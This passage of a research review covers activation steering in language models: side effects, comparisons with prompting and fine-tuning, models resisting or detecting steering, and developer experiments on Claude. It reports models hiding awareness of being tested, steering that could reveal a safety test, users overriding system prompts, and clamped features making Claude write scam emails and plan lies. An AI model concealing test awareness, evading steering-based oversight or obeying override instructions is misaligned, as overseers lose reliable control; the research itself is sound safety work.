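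A steering vector is named for its effect at the strengths someone has tested, and its effect may differ at other strengths. For example, a vector that reduces sycophancy at a coefficient of 1 may not reduce it further at 3. Two vectors that are harmless separately still need to be tested together. Even if a vector makes a model behave deceptively, the model may not represent deception along that direction.

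One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. A vector trained to do four things may behave strangely, while one averaged from contrast pairs may still correspond to a single concept. Hewitt replies that averaged activations are also odd, that trained vectors often steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define what makes a vector natural.

Ong and colleagues tested whether behavior scores rose linearly with the coefficient when they steered with averaged vectors. They found small but real departures from linearity within the range where text stayed fluent. Ordinary vectors therefore seem to behave fairly predictably at moderate strengths, at least in three small models. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, but the experiments show that researchers can't assume this for a new vector, or for an already tested vector at a new strength.

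### An edit that improved mathematics

Steering can also improve a model's capabilities. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at math without training it. The small model often repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Astra changed about 0.016% of the small model's weights, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

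Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the method from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text, much as in CAA, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u for looping.

Astra then built the correction into the weights. In two layers, it selected the 64 columns of the feed-forward output matrix that pushed hardest toward looping, and reversed their effect. A column that used to write an amount a along u now writes −5a. At each token, the edit changes the residual stream by

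x′ = x + (k · h) × u

where h is the feed-forward layer's internal activation and k is a fixed list of numbers. Zhi Wang, Brandon Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, point out that this is a form of activation steering. The direction is fixed, and the strength depends on the current activations. Astra changed the weights, but an experimenter could get the same result by leaving them alone and adding the push while the model runs.

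Takehi and colleagues presented the result as evidence that frontier models can read and write weights directly. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that Astra had used Python and up to 50 runs of the model, much as a human engineer would. The same push helped with several tasks, which matters more for the question of side effects. According to Barry, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

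The edit helped mostly by reducing the loops that had kept the model from using abilities it already had. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) tested the models with reasoning mode off, which avoids the loops. The original model scored 41.0% on MATH-500 and the edited model scored 37.2%, a small drop that could be due to chance. With reasoning on, the edited model scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and made no meaningful progress.

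Syed also found that constant steering vectors could reduce looping. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model raised accuracy from 11.5% to 45.8% on 96 problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Astra's edit did badly under tight limits because the edited model's answers were typically 23,000 tokens long, so Syed combined it with a second edit, trained by gradient descent, that made the model finish sooner. Accuracy was 59.8% with the second edit at quarter strength and 62.2% at half strength, but fell to 49.7% at full strength because the model stopped reasoning too early.

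### Whether side effects shrink with scale

The clearest comparison between sizes, from the two Gemma 3 models that Ong and colleagues steered, shows no sign that side effects shrink with scale. Steering significantly affected 33% of the tested pairs of behaviors in the 4-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The tests were slightly less sensitive in the larger model, so better detection can't explain the increase.

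Stronger steering might account for larger side effects in larger models. Ong and colleagues steered each model across the widest range of coefficients that kept its text fluent, and these ranges were generally wider in the larger model. For this reason, they compare effect sizes only within a model. Suppose a vector raises its target behavior by 1 point and another behavior by 0.25 in a small model, and by 2 points and 0.5 in a large one. The large model has twice the side effect, but the same side effect per point of intended change. A fair comparison would steer both models until the target behavior had changed equally, and then measure the side effects.

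The results from Claude 3 Sonnet do not fill this gap. Steering with persona vectors lowered MMLU scores in a 7-billion-parameter model, while Claude's scores held steady when the steering strength stayed within a certain range. Raj found that smaller models also have such a range. Nobody has matched the tests on Claude and the 7-billion-parameter model for steering strength or for effect on the target.

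Braun and colleagues provide the best evidence that steering damages larger models less. In their experiment, larger models wrote better summaries under steering that badly damaged small ones. The Gemma 3 test with the false bird fact suggests the opposite. Braun and colleagues measured damage only by the quality of summaries, and the Gemma 3 test used only five coding problems. So far, the differences in side effects between small and large models mostly reflect differences in what researchers steered and tested. None of these experiments measured how steering affects long, multi-step reasoning across several sizes of one model family, although Raj's math results suggest that damage is easiest to miss there.

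## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer can usually change a model's behavior with a prompt, which needs no access to the model's activations. Fine-tuning can build a change into the weights. Steering is therefore worth its side effects only if it does something better than these methods do. Larger and newer models tend to follow instructions better, so steering can fall behind prompting even if its effect sizes stay the same.

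The GPT-2 experiments hardly tested steering against prompting, because their only comparison was with a bare word in front of the text.

### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same test. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and steered each at two layers. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts from published labels of SAE features. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction and include the concept in its answer.

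1. GPT-4o mini writes 72 answers that contain the concept, and the model under study writes 72 ordinary answers. The experimenters use these to make vectors or to fine-tune the model.
2. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept, and the experimenters put it before each instruction.
3. For steering, the model answers ten new instructions at 14 strengths. Five of the instructions determine the best strength for that concept, and the other five supply the score.
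4. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The overall score is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that only hints at the concept (rated 2, 2 and 1) scores 1.5. The table shows each model's results averaged over two layers.

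| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations in a few dimensions) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts only | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through a small set of extra weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

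Prompting improved by half in the larger model, while the steering vectors performed the same as before. The two models were not tested on exactly the same concepts, because each layer had its own list. Easier concepts probably don't explain prompting's gain, though, since they should have helped the other methods too.

The difference in means steered poorly, even though it was among the best methods at detecting concepts. It scored 0.94 at recognizing texts that contained a given concept, slightly above a prompted judge, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

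SAE features ranked low even though the benchmark's concepts were taken from the features' own labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the automated process that produced those labels often describes single words and misses broader ideas. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used supervision to select and label the features, and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from picking the wrong feature for a concept, though LoRA itself scored far below prompting in the 9-billion-parameter model.

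### Training a better vector

Vectors can also improve a great deal with better training. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, developed Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which trains a vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. With the vector added, training increases

β × (mean log-probability per token of the concept answer) − (mean log-probability per token of the plain answer)

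The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model gives the concept answer a low probability, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The other half of the training removes the vector's direction from the activations and rewards the answer without the concept. An earlier method, BiPO, keeps the steered model close to the original, which the researchers suspected would make BiPO less effective when the desired behavior is far from the model's normal behavior.

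They tested RePS on four Gemma models. For the two smaller ones, the table shows the earlier of two layers, where steering worked better.

| Model | Prompting | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.698 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the vector's score was more than halfway from ReFT-r1's (0.630 at this layer) to prompting's. The vector beat prompting only in the smallest model. In the other three, it reached 82% or 83% of the prompt's score.

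The jump between 9 and 12 billion parameters is partly due to differences other than size. The Gemma 3 models are from a newer generation, and the experimenters tested them on 100 concepts and let them write up to 768 tokens instead of 128. Only the last two rows allow a fair comparison of sizes. Between 12 and 27 billion parameters, prompting gained 0.06 and the vector gained 0.04, so prompting's lead grew by only 0.02.

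Most of the improvement over *AxBench* came from simpler changes to training rather than from the new objective, RePS. *AxBench* had included a vector trained only to make concept answers more probable, and it scored 0.02 in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. Wu, Yu and colleagues used the same objective but varied the steering strength at random during training and searched more widely for good settings, which raised the score to 0.79. RePS added another 0.10 at that layer, but only 0.01 in the 12-billion-parameter model. A weak result for trained vectors may therefore be poor evidence of how steerable the model is.

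The steering vector compared better with fine-tuning in the larger model. In the 2-billion-parameter model, LoRA trained with RePS scored about 0.80, above both the vector and the prompt. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the vector scored 1.27, LoRA 0.98 and LoReFT 0.44. The researchers think a longer search for settings might have helped LoRA and LoReFT, which are more flexible methods.

### What happened on Gemini 1.5

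At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja ran the comparison on commercial models. CAA had worked on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested that it did not work on Gemini 1.5, so they trained vectors with BiPO, which they call BiDPO. They used 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The vector was meant to make the correct answer more probable when added and less probable when subtracted. During training they tested the vectors at a relative strength of only about 0.05.

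The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA for two successive versions of Gemini 1.5. The first version's figures are for Flash, the smaller of the two models tested. The few-shot prompt contains all 256 training questions with their answers.

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| Few-shot prompting | 78.8% | 95% |
| BiDPO vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
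| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

On the first version, the vector scored about 12 points higher than the prompt and nearly matched LoRA. Some vectors gained about 11 points with little loss on multiple-choice tests of general ability, and a team inside Google preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt. Training on a single question raised accuracy by more than 10 points. The main concern was that steering lowered MMLU scores when the model reasoned step by step before answering, so the researchers concluded that a production model would need conditional steering.

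The vector gained slightly more on the second version than on the first, but the prompt now gained 20 points, more than the vector. The team inside Google now preferred the system prompt. Training on a single question no longer helped, and steering made free-form answers slightly worse in a blind comparison. The project ended after these results, which Turner called largely negative.

The second version was a moderate upgrade that was better at following instructions and learning from examples. Nothing suggests that it had many more parameters, so this result doesn't show an effect of scale. In hindsight, Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version had been unusually bad at learning from examples in its prompt, which made steering look better than it was. Turner had once expected steering to bring out abilities in frontier models that prompts could not, but on these questions a long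 prompt was enough to bring them out.

The researchers also came to regard multiple-choice TruthfulQA as a poor measure, because a vector might raise the score by learning superficial patterns in the answers. An apparent improvement on another test of made-up answers came from reversed labels. BiDPO may also have been a weak choice of method. On the *AxBench* concepts in Gemma 2 9B, BiPO scored about 0.2 and RePS scored 0.89 at its better layer. But that task is very different from answering factual questions, so it is unclear whether RePS would have changed the outcome on Gemini.

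LoRA scores higher but trains many more parameters. In a model with 50 layers, a LoRA of a commonly used size has about 12,800 times as many trainable parameters as one steering vector. The difference in size was much smaller on Gemini, where the LoRAs were of the smallest possible kind. The two approaches are otherwise close, since a vector added at every token acts as a bias term, a constant that some networks already include among their weights. Zhi Wang and colleagues, who had shown that Astra's weight edit amounts to activation steering, improved it further with a small amount of training. They kept the direction fixed and trained only the part that sets the steering strength.

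### Counting more of the side effects

*AxBench* penalizes a method for disfluent or irrelevant answers but not for other damage. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues published a broader evaluation, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They compared 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning, in the same two Gemma 2 models. Their 15 measures include knowledge, mathematics, jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness. They ran each adjustable method at a range of strengths and plotted how strongly the concept appeared in the answers against an average of eleven kinds of damage.

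Some activation methods produced a stronger effect than prompting, but none did so in either model without doing more damage. The most effective, A-PSR, applies learned directions at every layer and adjusts their strength for each token. It beat prompting on the *AxBench* score, so the ranking depends on how many side effects the evaluation counts.

Part of the evaluation tested whether steering still works when the instruction is in another language. These results are for 50 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The middle three columns show changes in the judge's scores, on a scale of 0 to 2, for English instructions. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the combined score remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

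| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The steering vectors performed worse in other languages than in English, mostly because the text became less fluent. With difference-in-means vectors, the concept appeared about as often as in English, but fluency fell by more than twice as much. Checking only for the concept would not have detected this.

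Yang and colleagues also found that trained methods generally balanced effect and damage better than training-free ones. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the steering direction removed or reversed the improvement, so the improvement did not come from disturbing the model alone.

Both models date from 2024 and have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the evaluation does not show whether prompting's lead is larger in current models. The Gemini and *AxBench* results both suggest that the lead grows as models get better at following instructions.

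### Vectors from single neurons

It may be possible to get a good steering vector without training one. A feed-forward layer consists of units called neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. In effect, each of these is a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. Shone and Dunlap took these vectors from open models and steered with them directly (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Anthropic, November 2026).

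Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons based on the passages that activate each neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. The neuron vectors steered about as well as trained methods, without labeled examples or any training of their own.

A neuron's activity can be misleading, which is one reason to look at its contribution. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name. In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

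This seems to conflict with the poor results of untrained methods in the Gemma evaluations. A possible explanation is that models already contain good steering directions, but averages and badly labeled SAE features miss them. The improvement that Jørgensen and Hansen got by relabeling features supports this explanation. If it is correct, good vectors could become much easier to make, but even if they matched trained vectors, they would still do worse than prompting on most of the tests above.

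### Where a prompt falls short

The *AxBench* tasks suit prompting well because their targets, such as "terms related to apple trees", are easy to describe, and a model that follows instructions only has to mention them. The case for steering is stronger when a developer needs fine control over the strength of the effect, when someone else's text contradicts the developer's prompt, or when the model can't produce the target behavior on request.

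A steering coefficient can take any value, while a prompt offers only rough gradations such as "slightly" or "very". Llama 3.3 70B, for example, asked clarifying questions steadily more often as the coefficient increased. Stronger settings can also change a model's behavior more than a prompt does, as A-PSR did, but they cause damage. The behavior does not always change smoothly with the coefficient, however. Hewitt showed that one vector produced entirely different behavior at different strengths.

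The evidence on contradictory text is stronger, and larger model size helped steering in this case. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to stop Gemma 3 models from showing 20 specific behaviors, such as including a telephone number in an answer, by either forbidding the behavior in a system prompt or subtracting a RePS vector. The user's message then told the model to ignore its system prompt. Higher scores, again out of 2, mean the model avoided the behavior while still writing a fluent and relevant answer.

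| Defense | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The vector scored about twice as high as the better prompt in the smaller model and 2.7 times as high in the larger one. The researchers attribute the prompts' decline to better instruction-following, which makes a model more likely to obey a user who tells it to disregard earlier instructions. The vector's score also fell somewhat, but a user cannot cancel the vector by telling the model to disregard it.

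When users asked for a forbidden concept without attacking the system prompt, however, prompting suppressed it better than the vector did (1.26 against 1.03 in the larger model). Against a different attack, which fills the prompt with examples of the model breaking its rules, the vector did about as well as a system prompt placed after the user's message, though the model tended to reveal that prompt's contents. Training a model to give its system prompt priority might provide some of the same protection without steering.

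The remaining argument for steering is that it does not depend on the model's cooperation. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that telling a deceptive model to be honest may not work, whereas steering acts directly on its activations. But a developer may lack the examples of rare misbehavior needed to build contrast pairs, and so may have to train a vector on a single example. The Gemini results are a reason for caution, since the large gain from one training question disappeared after a model update.

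Evaluation awareness is a similar case. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. A prompt that tells the model it is not being tested may only increase its suspicion. Steering can target the representation directly, as *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3* did with SAE features in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

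## Models that notice or resist steering

Steering does not require a model's cooperation, but the model may still react to it. A steered model can return to its original task partway through an answer, as Golden Gate Claude did when it tried to change the subject. If asked, it may also report that something has altered its activations. The Gemma 3 false-fact test was based on the assumption that models recover from weak steering, but it did not examine how.

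### Restarts in Llama 3.3 70B

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recover while the vector is still being applied. They call this endogenous steering resistance because it comes from the model itself. They tested Llama 3 chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion.

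1. The experimenters ask one of 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate a probability.
2. They pick an SAE feature unrelated to the question and add its direction to the residual stream at every token of the answer. They use only fairly concrete features, because models seldom recognize abstract steering as abnormal.
3. They set the strength separately for each feature, so that the model's first attempt at an answer scores about 30 out of 100 on average.
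4. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, splits the answer wherever the model explicitly starts again, for example with "wait, that's not right". It scores each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answers the question and avoids the feature's topic.

In one example, the experimenters asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still included an irrelevant mention of Snell's law, a rule from optics.

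The main result is the product of two rates:

resistance rate = (share of answers with a restart) × (share of those that improve)

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 answers (about 360), and about 51% of those (about 185) ended with a better attempt than the first. Its resistance rate, the product of these two percentages, was about 3.8%. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers, and each had a resistance rate below 1%. Gemma 2 2B restarted only five times in 4,948 answers, too few to give a meaningful success rate.

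Resistance also occurred only in a narrow range of strengths. It was most common just below the calibrated level, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover. When the experimenters applied one strength to all features instead of calibrating each separately, the resistance rate never rose above 1.0%. The source of the vector mattered less. Vectors made from the activations for random Wikipedia article titles produced resistance in 3.6% of 278 answers.

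McKenzie and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Only one of their models resisted noticeably, and Gemma 2 27B did not, although it is more than three times as large as Llama 3.1 8B. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 of 80, partly because that layer gave clearer results, but steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 of 32. This left the larger model 47 layers in which to react, compared with 13 for the smaller one.

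The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed cases where smaller models recovered without announcing it. A second judge looked for silent recovery, but it was unreliable. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that this judge had scored 8 or higher.

### Whether the model detects the vector or reads its own text

Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers, so steering causes the restarts. The model might be responding to the disturbance in its activations, or it might be correcting the off-topic text it has just written, as it would any other mistake.

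To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenters gave an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers as the start of its own answer.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, continuing off-topic text | 7.0% to 13.5% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | 2% to 3% | about 50% |

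The steered rate is lower here than in the main experiment because the test required long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the model corrected itself early. The unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one and succeeded nearly twice as often. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes the correction worse.

After a restart, the model can stay on topic even though the vector is still pushing it away, possibly because each on-topic sentence makes the next one more likely to be on topic. The experimenters tested this on 447 episodes of successful recovery, using a simpler relevance score. Steered text with no prefix averaged 8.7. When they gave the steered model a clean on-topic passage as long as its own correction, the continuation averaged 30.4. The text the model had actually written after correcting itself averaged 54.5, so on-topic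 context explains roughly half of the improvement.

McKenzie and colleagues regard the other half as the main thing to explain. The model's own correction might provide better context than a generic passage, correcting itself might activate other mechanisms, or the model might use the disturbance to identify what to suppress. Their choice of episodes could also explain part of it. They included only episodes in which the last attempt had improved, which in effect selected the model's own text for success, but they didn't filter the continuations of the clean passage in this way.

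The activity of 26 SAE features in the model differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the resistance rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing similar random features reduced neither. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 lowered successful recoveries from about 12 to 9 in roughly 240 answers, a difference too small to confirm the effect.

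These features help produce restarts, but they don't simply detect off-topic text, since about half of them were no more active on such text than on normal answers. They do become more active before the model announces its mistake, but by then it has already written the off-topic words. The experiments therefore support internal monitoring only in the weak sense that the model tracks whether its text fits the question, and they don't show that it detects the steering vector.

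### Prompting and training for self-correction

Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its resistance rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same, at 47%.

The prompt had a larger effect in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues don't take this as proof that the prompt activates an existing monitor, because larger models may simply be more likely to produce phrases such as "let me try again" when told to watch for mistakes.

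Training had a similar limit. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented answers that strayed from the question, admitted it and recovered, training the model to produce only the recovery part. Adding more of these examples to the training data made the model restart more often under steering but did not change its success rate. The team tried only one training recipe and did not steer the model during training. Doing so might have taught it to recover more effectively.

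### Asking Claude about injected thoughts

Restarts are indirect evidence of detection, and asking the model is a more direct test. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they noticed one. This procedure, called concept injection, combines ordinary activation steering with a question to the model.

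To make a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a detection only if the model said it noticed an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could write about dust and then infer from its own words that the concept had been injected.

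| Models | Correct detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20% at the best layer and strength | 0 in 100 trials |
| Seven other released models, from Claude 3 to Sonnet 4 | lower | 0 in 100 trials |
| Versions trained to avoid refusals | varied | high in some |
| Base models | no better than their false-positive rate | fairly high |

The two most capable models were best at detection, but among the others detection did not closely follow capability. Lindsey concludes that strong performance requires post-training, and notes that the Claude models differ in too many ways to tell what causes the gaps in their performance.

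The best layer in Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through. The model noticed nothing if the vector was too weak, and the concept dominated the answer if it was too strong. In some failures the model denied noticing anything while writing about the concept, as when it answered, with the "ocean" vector, that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey added a vector for "amphitheaters" at a later layer, Opus 4.1 first denied noticing anything, then wrote the word, called this odd and changed its answer. This resembles a restart in Llama, because the model appears to have reacted to its own text.

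Detection depended heavily on what the model was asked. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized the concept. Developers who steer a model in ordinary use do not tell it so, and the 20% detection rate under the more explicit question therefore probably overstates how often the model would mention the steering.

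Steering can also make a model less likely to notice that its output was tampered with. Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically called it an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations before the forced word, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it.

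### Replications on open models

The vector might just make the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking the model unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post that repeated the experiment on 14 open models, argues that this test is too weak.

As in the comparisons between model sizes, equal changes in logits can produce very different changes in probability. The same push toward "yes" could raise its probability from 0.7% to 27% on the question about injected thoughts, but only from 0.005% to 0.25% on whether the Earth is flat. The model would then seem to detect injections, even though steering had shifted the logits equally on both questions.

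*Introspection or entropy?* therefore compared the logit gaps directly. Averaged over the 14 models, injection moved answers to the detection question no further toward "yes" than answers to the factual questions. But individual models differed greatly. Detection answers moved much further than factual ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and much less far in a 32-billion-parameter one. Injection generally pushed confident answers toward uncertainty. It lowered models' confidence that the Earth isn't flat and, in several cases, that it is round.

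The post also asked models about one concept while injecting the vector for another. A model that could read its own activations should say "yes" to a question about oceans more often when the injected vector is for oceans than when it is for masquerades. None of the 14 models did so reliably. In the original test, models may have named the concept correctly simply because the vector was still active after they said "yes" and made its concept the most likely next word.

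Other replications mostly reached similar conclusions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) attributed Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success at yes-or-no detection to a general shift toward answering "yes". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in large Qwen and Llama models and found that the models could often detect an injection but named the wrong concept, most commonly "apple". "Apple" was also among the most common false reports from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. These wrong answers seem to come from the models' tendency to name certain concepts rather than from the injected vector.

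Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to their input, which suggests a general ability to notice anomalies. Lindsey had proposed anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, so the disagreement is partly about whether it counts as introspection. Some models can react to a vector without being able to identify it, and this matters more for steering than what the ability is called.

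The strongest positive result from an open model comes from *Latent Introspection* (2026). The experimenters steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it read the first part of a conversation and removed the vector before the model wrote anything, so an active vector could not have put the concept into its answer. The model almost always denied that a concept had been injected, but its internal computations carried a signal of the injection. A prompt with more information about how injection works raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) similarly reports that a trained steering vector brought out an ability to detect injections that ordinary prompts had not revealed.

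Size alone doesn't give a model the ability to notice steering. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* found no effect in an open 405-billion-parameter model, even after a search over layers and strengths. The test required the model both to notice that a concept had been injected and to name it, so it could have missed a weaker ability to notice only that something was wrong.

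*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 4, 2026) is a review that repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-knowledge. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models whose activations only their developers can access, and Shiller argues that those developers now have to show that their models are different. Lindsey's 20% detection rate with no false positives is still hard to explain as a general shift toward answering "yes", but Claude has not been tested in the ways that the open models failed.

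### Training models to detect steering

Fine-tuning can teach models to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* trained seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report when a vector had been added and to name its concept. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts absent from the fine-tuning data, with no false alarms on unsteered text. The models detected vectors made by other methods more often when those vectors were closer in direction to the training vectors (a correlation above 0.9).

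Fine-tuning taught the models to detect steering by building on an effect they already showed, in which a vector added at one layer predictably changes later layers. Training rotated those changes so that many different vectors produced changes in one shared direction, and the model then only had to detect that direction. This explains why an unfamiliar kind of vector could go undetected.

Training did not make the models harder to steer, and on PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering affected them 4 to 25 percentage points more than before. Even without steering, they complied with 22 percentage points more of the harmful requests in a safety test. They had learned to report a problem but not to correct it, much like the Llama model that learned to restart without learning to recover.

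### Protection and interference

Someone with access to an open model's activations could steer it toward harmful answers, so a model that resisted steering would be harder to misuse. But developers also use steering to make models more honest or less aware of being tested. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot tell helpful steering from hostile steering, so resistance would interfere with both.

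Explicit resistance is currently too rare to do much to stop attackers or hinder developers who steer a model. Even with the most effective prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recovered in fewer than one answer in six, and an attacker could steer harder or remove the features that help the model restart its answer. A developer steering toward honesty would probably meet even less resistance than in these experiments, because an honest answer still fits the question and gives the model no off-topic text to correct. McKenzie and colleagues did not test vectors for honesty, harmful content or evaluation awareness, which they list as an open problem.

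A model that detects steering could spoil a safety test even if it doesn't resist. If a developer steers a model to suppress its awareness of being tested, the steering may be a sign that a test is under way, and a model trained as in *Steering Awareness* could report it. Asking an ordinary model whether it notices anything is not enough to rule out detection, because Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's answers denied the injection even though there was a signal of it inside the model.

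## Developers' experiments inside frontier models

Nearly all steering experiments on frontier models come from the models' developers. The early ones tested what individual features do. Since 2025 Anthropic has also used steering to find out whether its models behave well in safety tests only because they recognize that they are being tested.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet to test whether SAE features affect what the model writes, since a feature that is active on text about a bridge might play no part in the text that follows. At the model's middle layer, they used the SAE to split the residual stream into features and a remainder that the features did not capture. They clamped one feature, recombined the features with the unchanged remainder, and let the later layers run as usual. Keeping the remainder prevented the SAE's errors from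 distorting the output.

With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. Another experiment used a feature that was active on programming mistakes. Clamping it high on a correct program made Claude predict an error message, and clamping it to a negative value on a program with a bug made Claude predict the output the program would have given without the bug. A vector that merely made Claude write about errors could explain the error message but not the bug-free output.

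Several other features were relevant to safety. The table gives the clamped value as a multiple of each feature's normal maximum.

| Feature | Value | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | 5 | Wrote a scam email, which it normally refused to do |
| Insecure code | 5 | Added a memory bug that an attacker could exploit |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented a common saying |
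| Secrecy | 5 | Planned in its private notes to lie to the user |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist text and condemning itself for it |

These examples show that steering could act on concepts as abstract as secrecy in a commercial model, whereas GPT-2's vectors had mostly changed topic and tone. They are single examples without success rates, so they don't establish how reliably steering worked. Anthropic's later evaluation of 29 features found that a feature's label predicted its effects poorly.

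### A misaligned persona in GPT-4o

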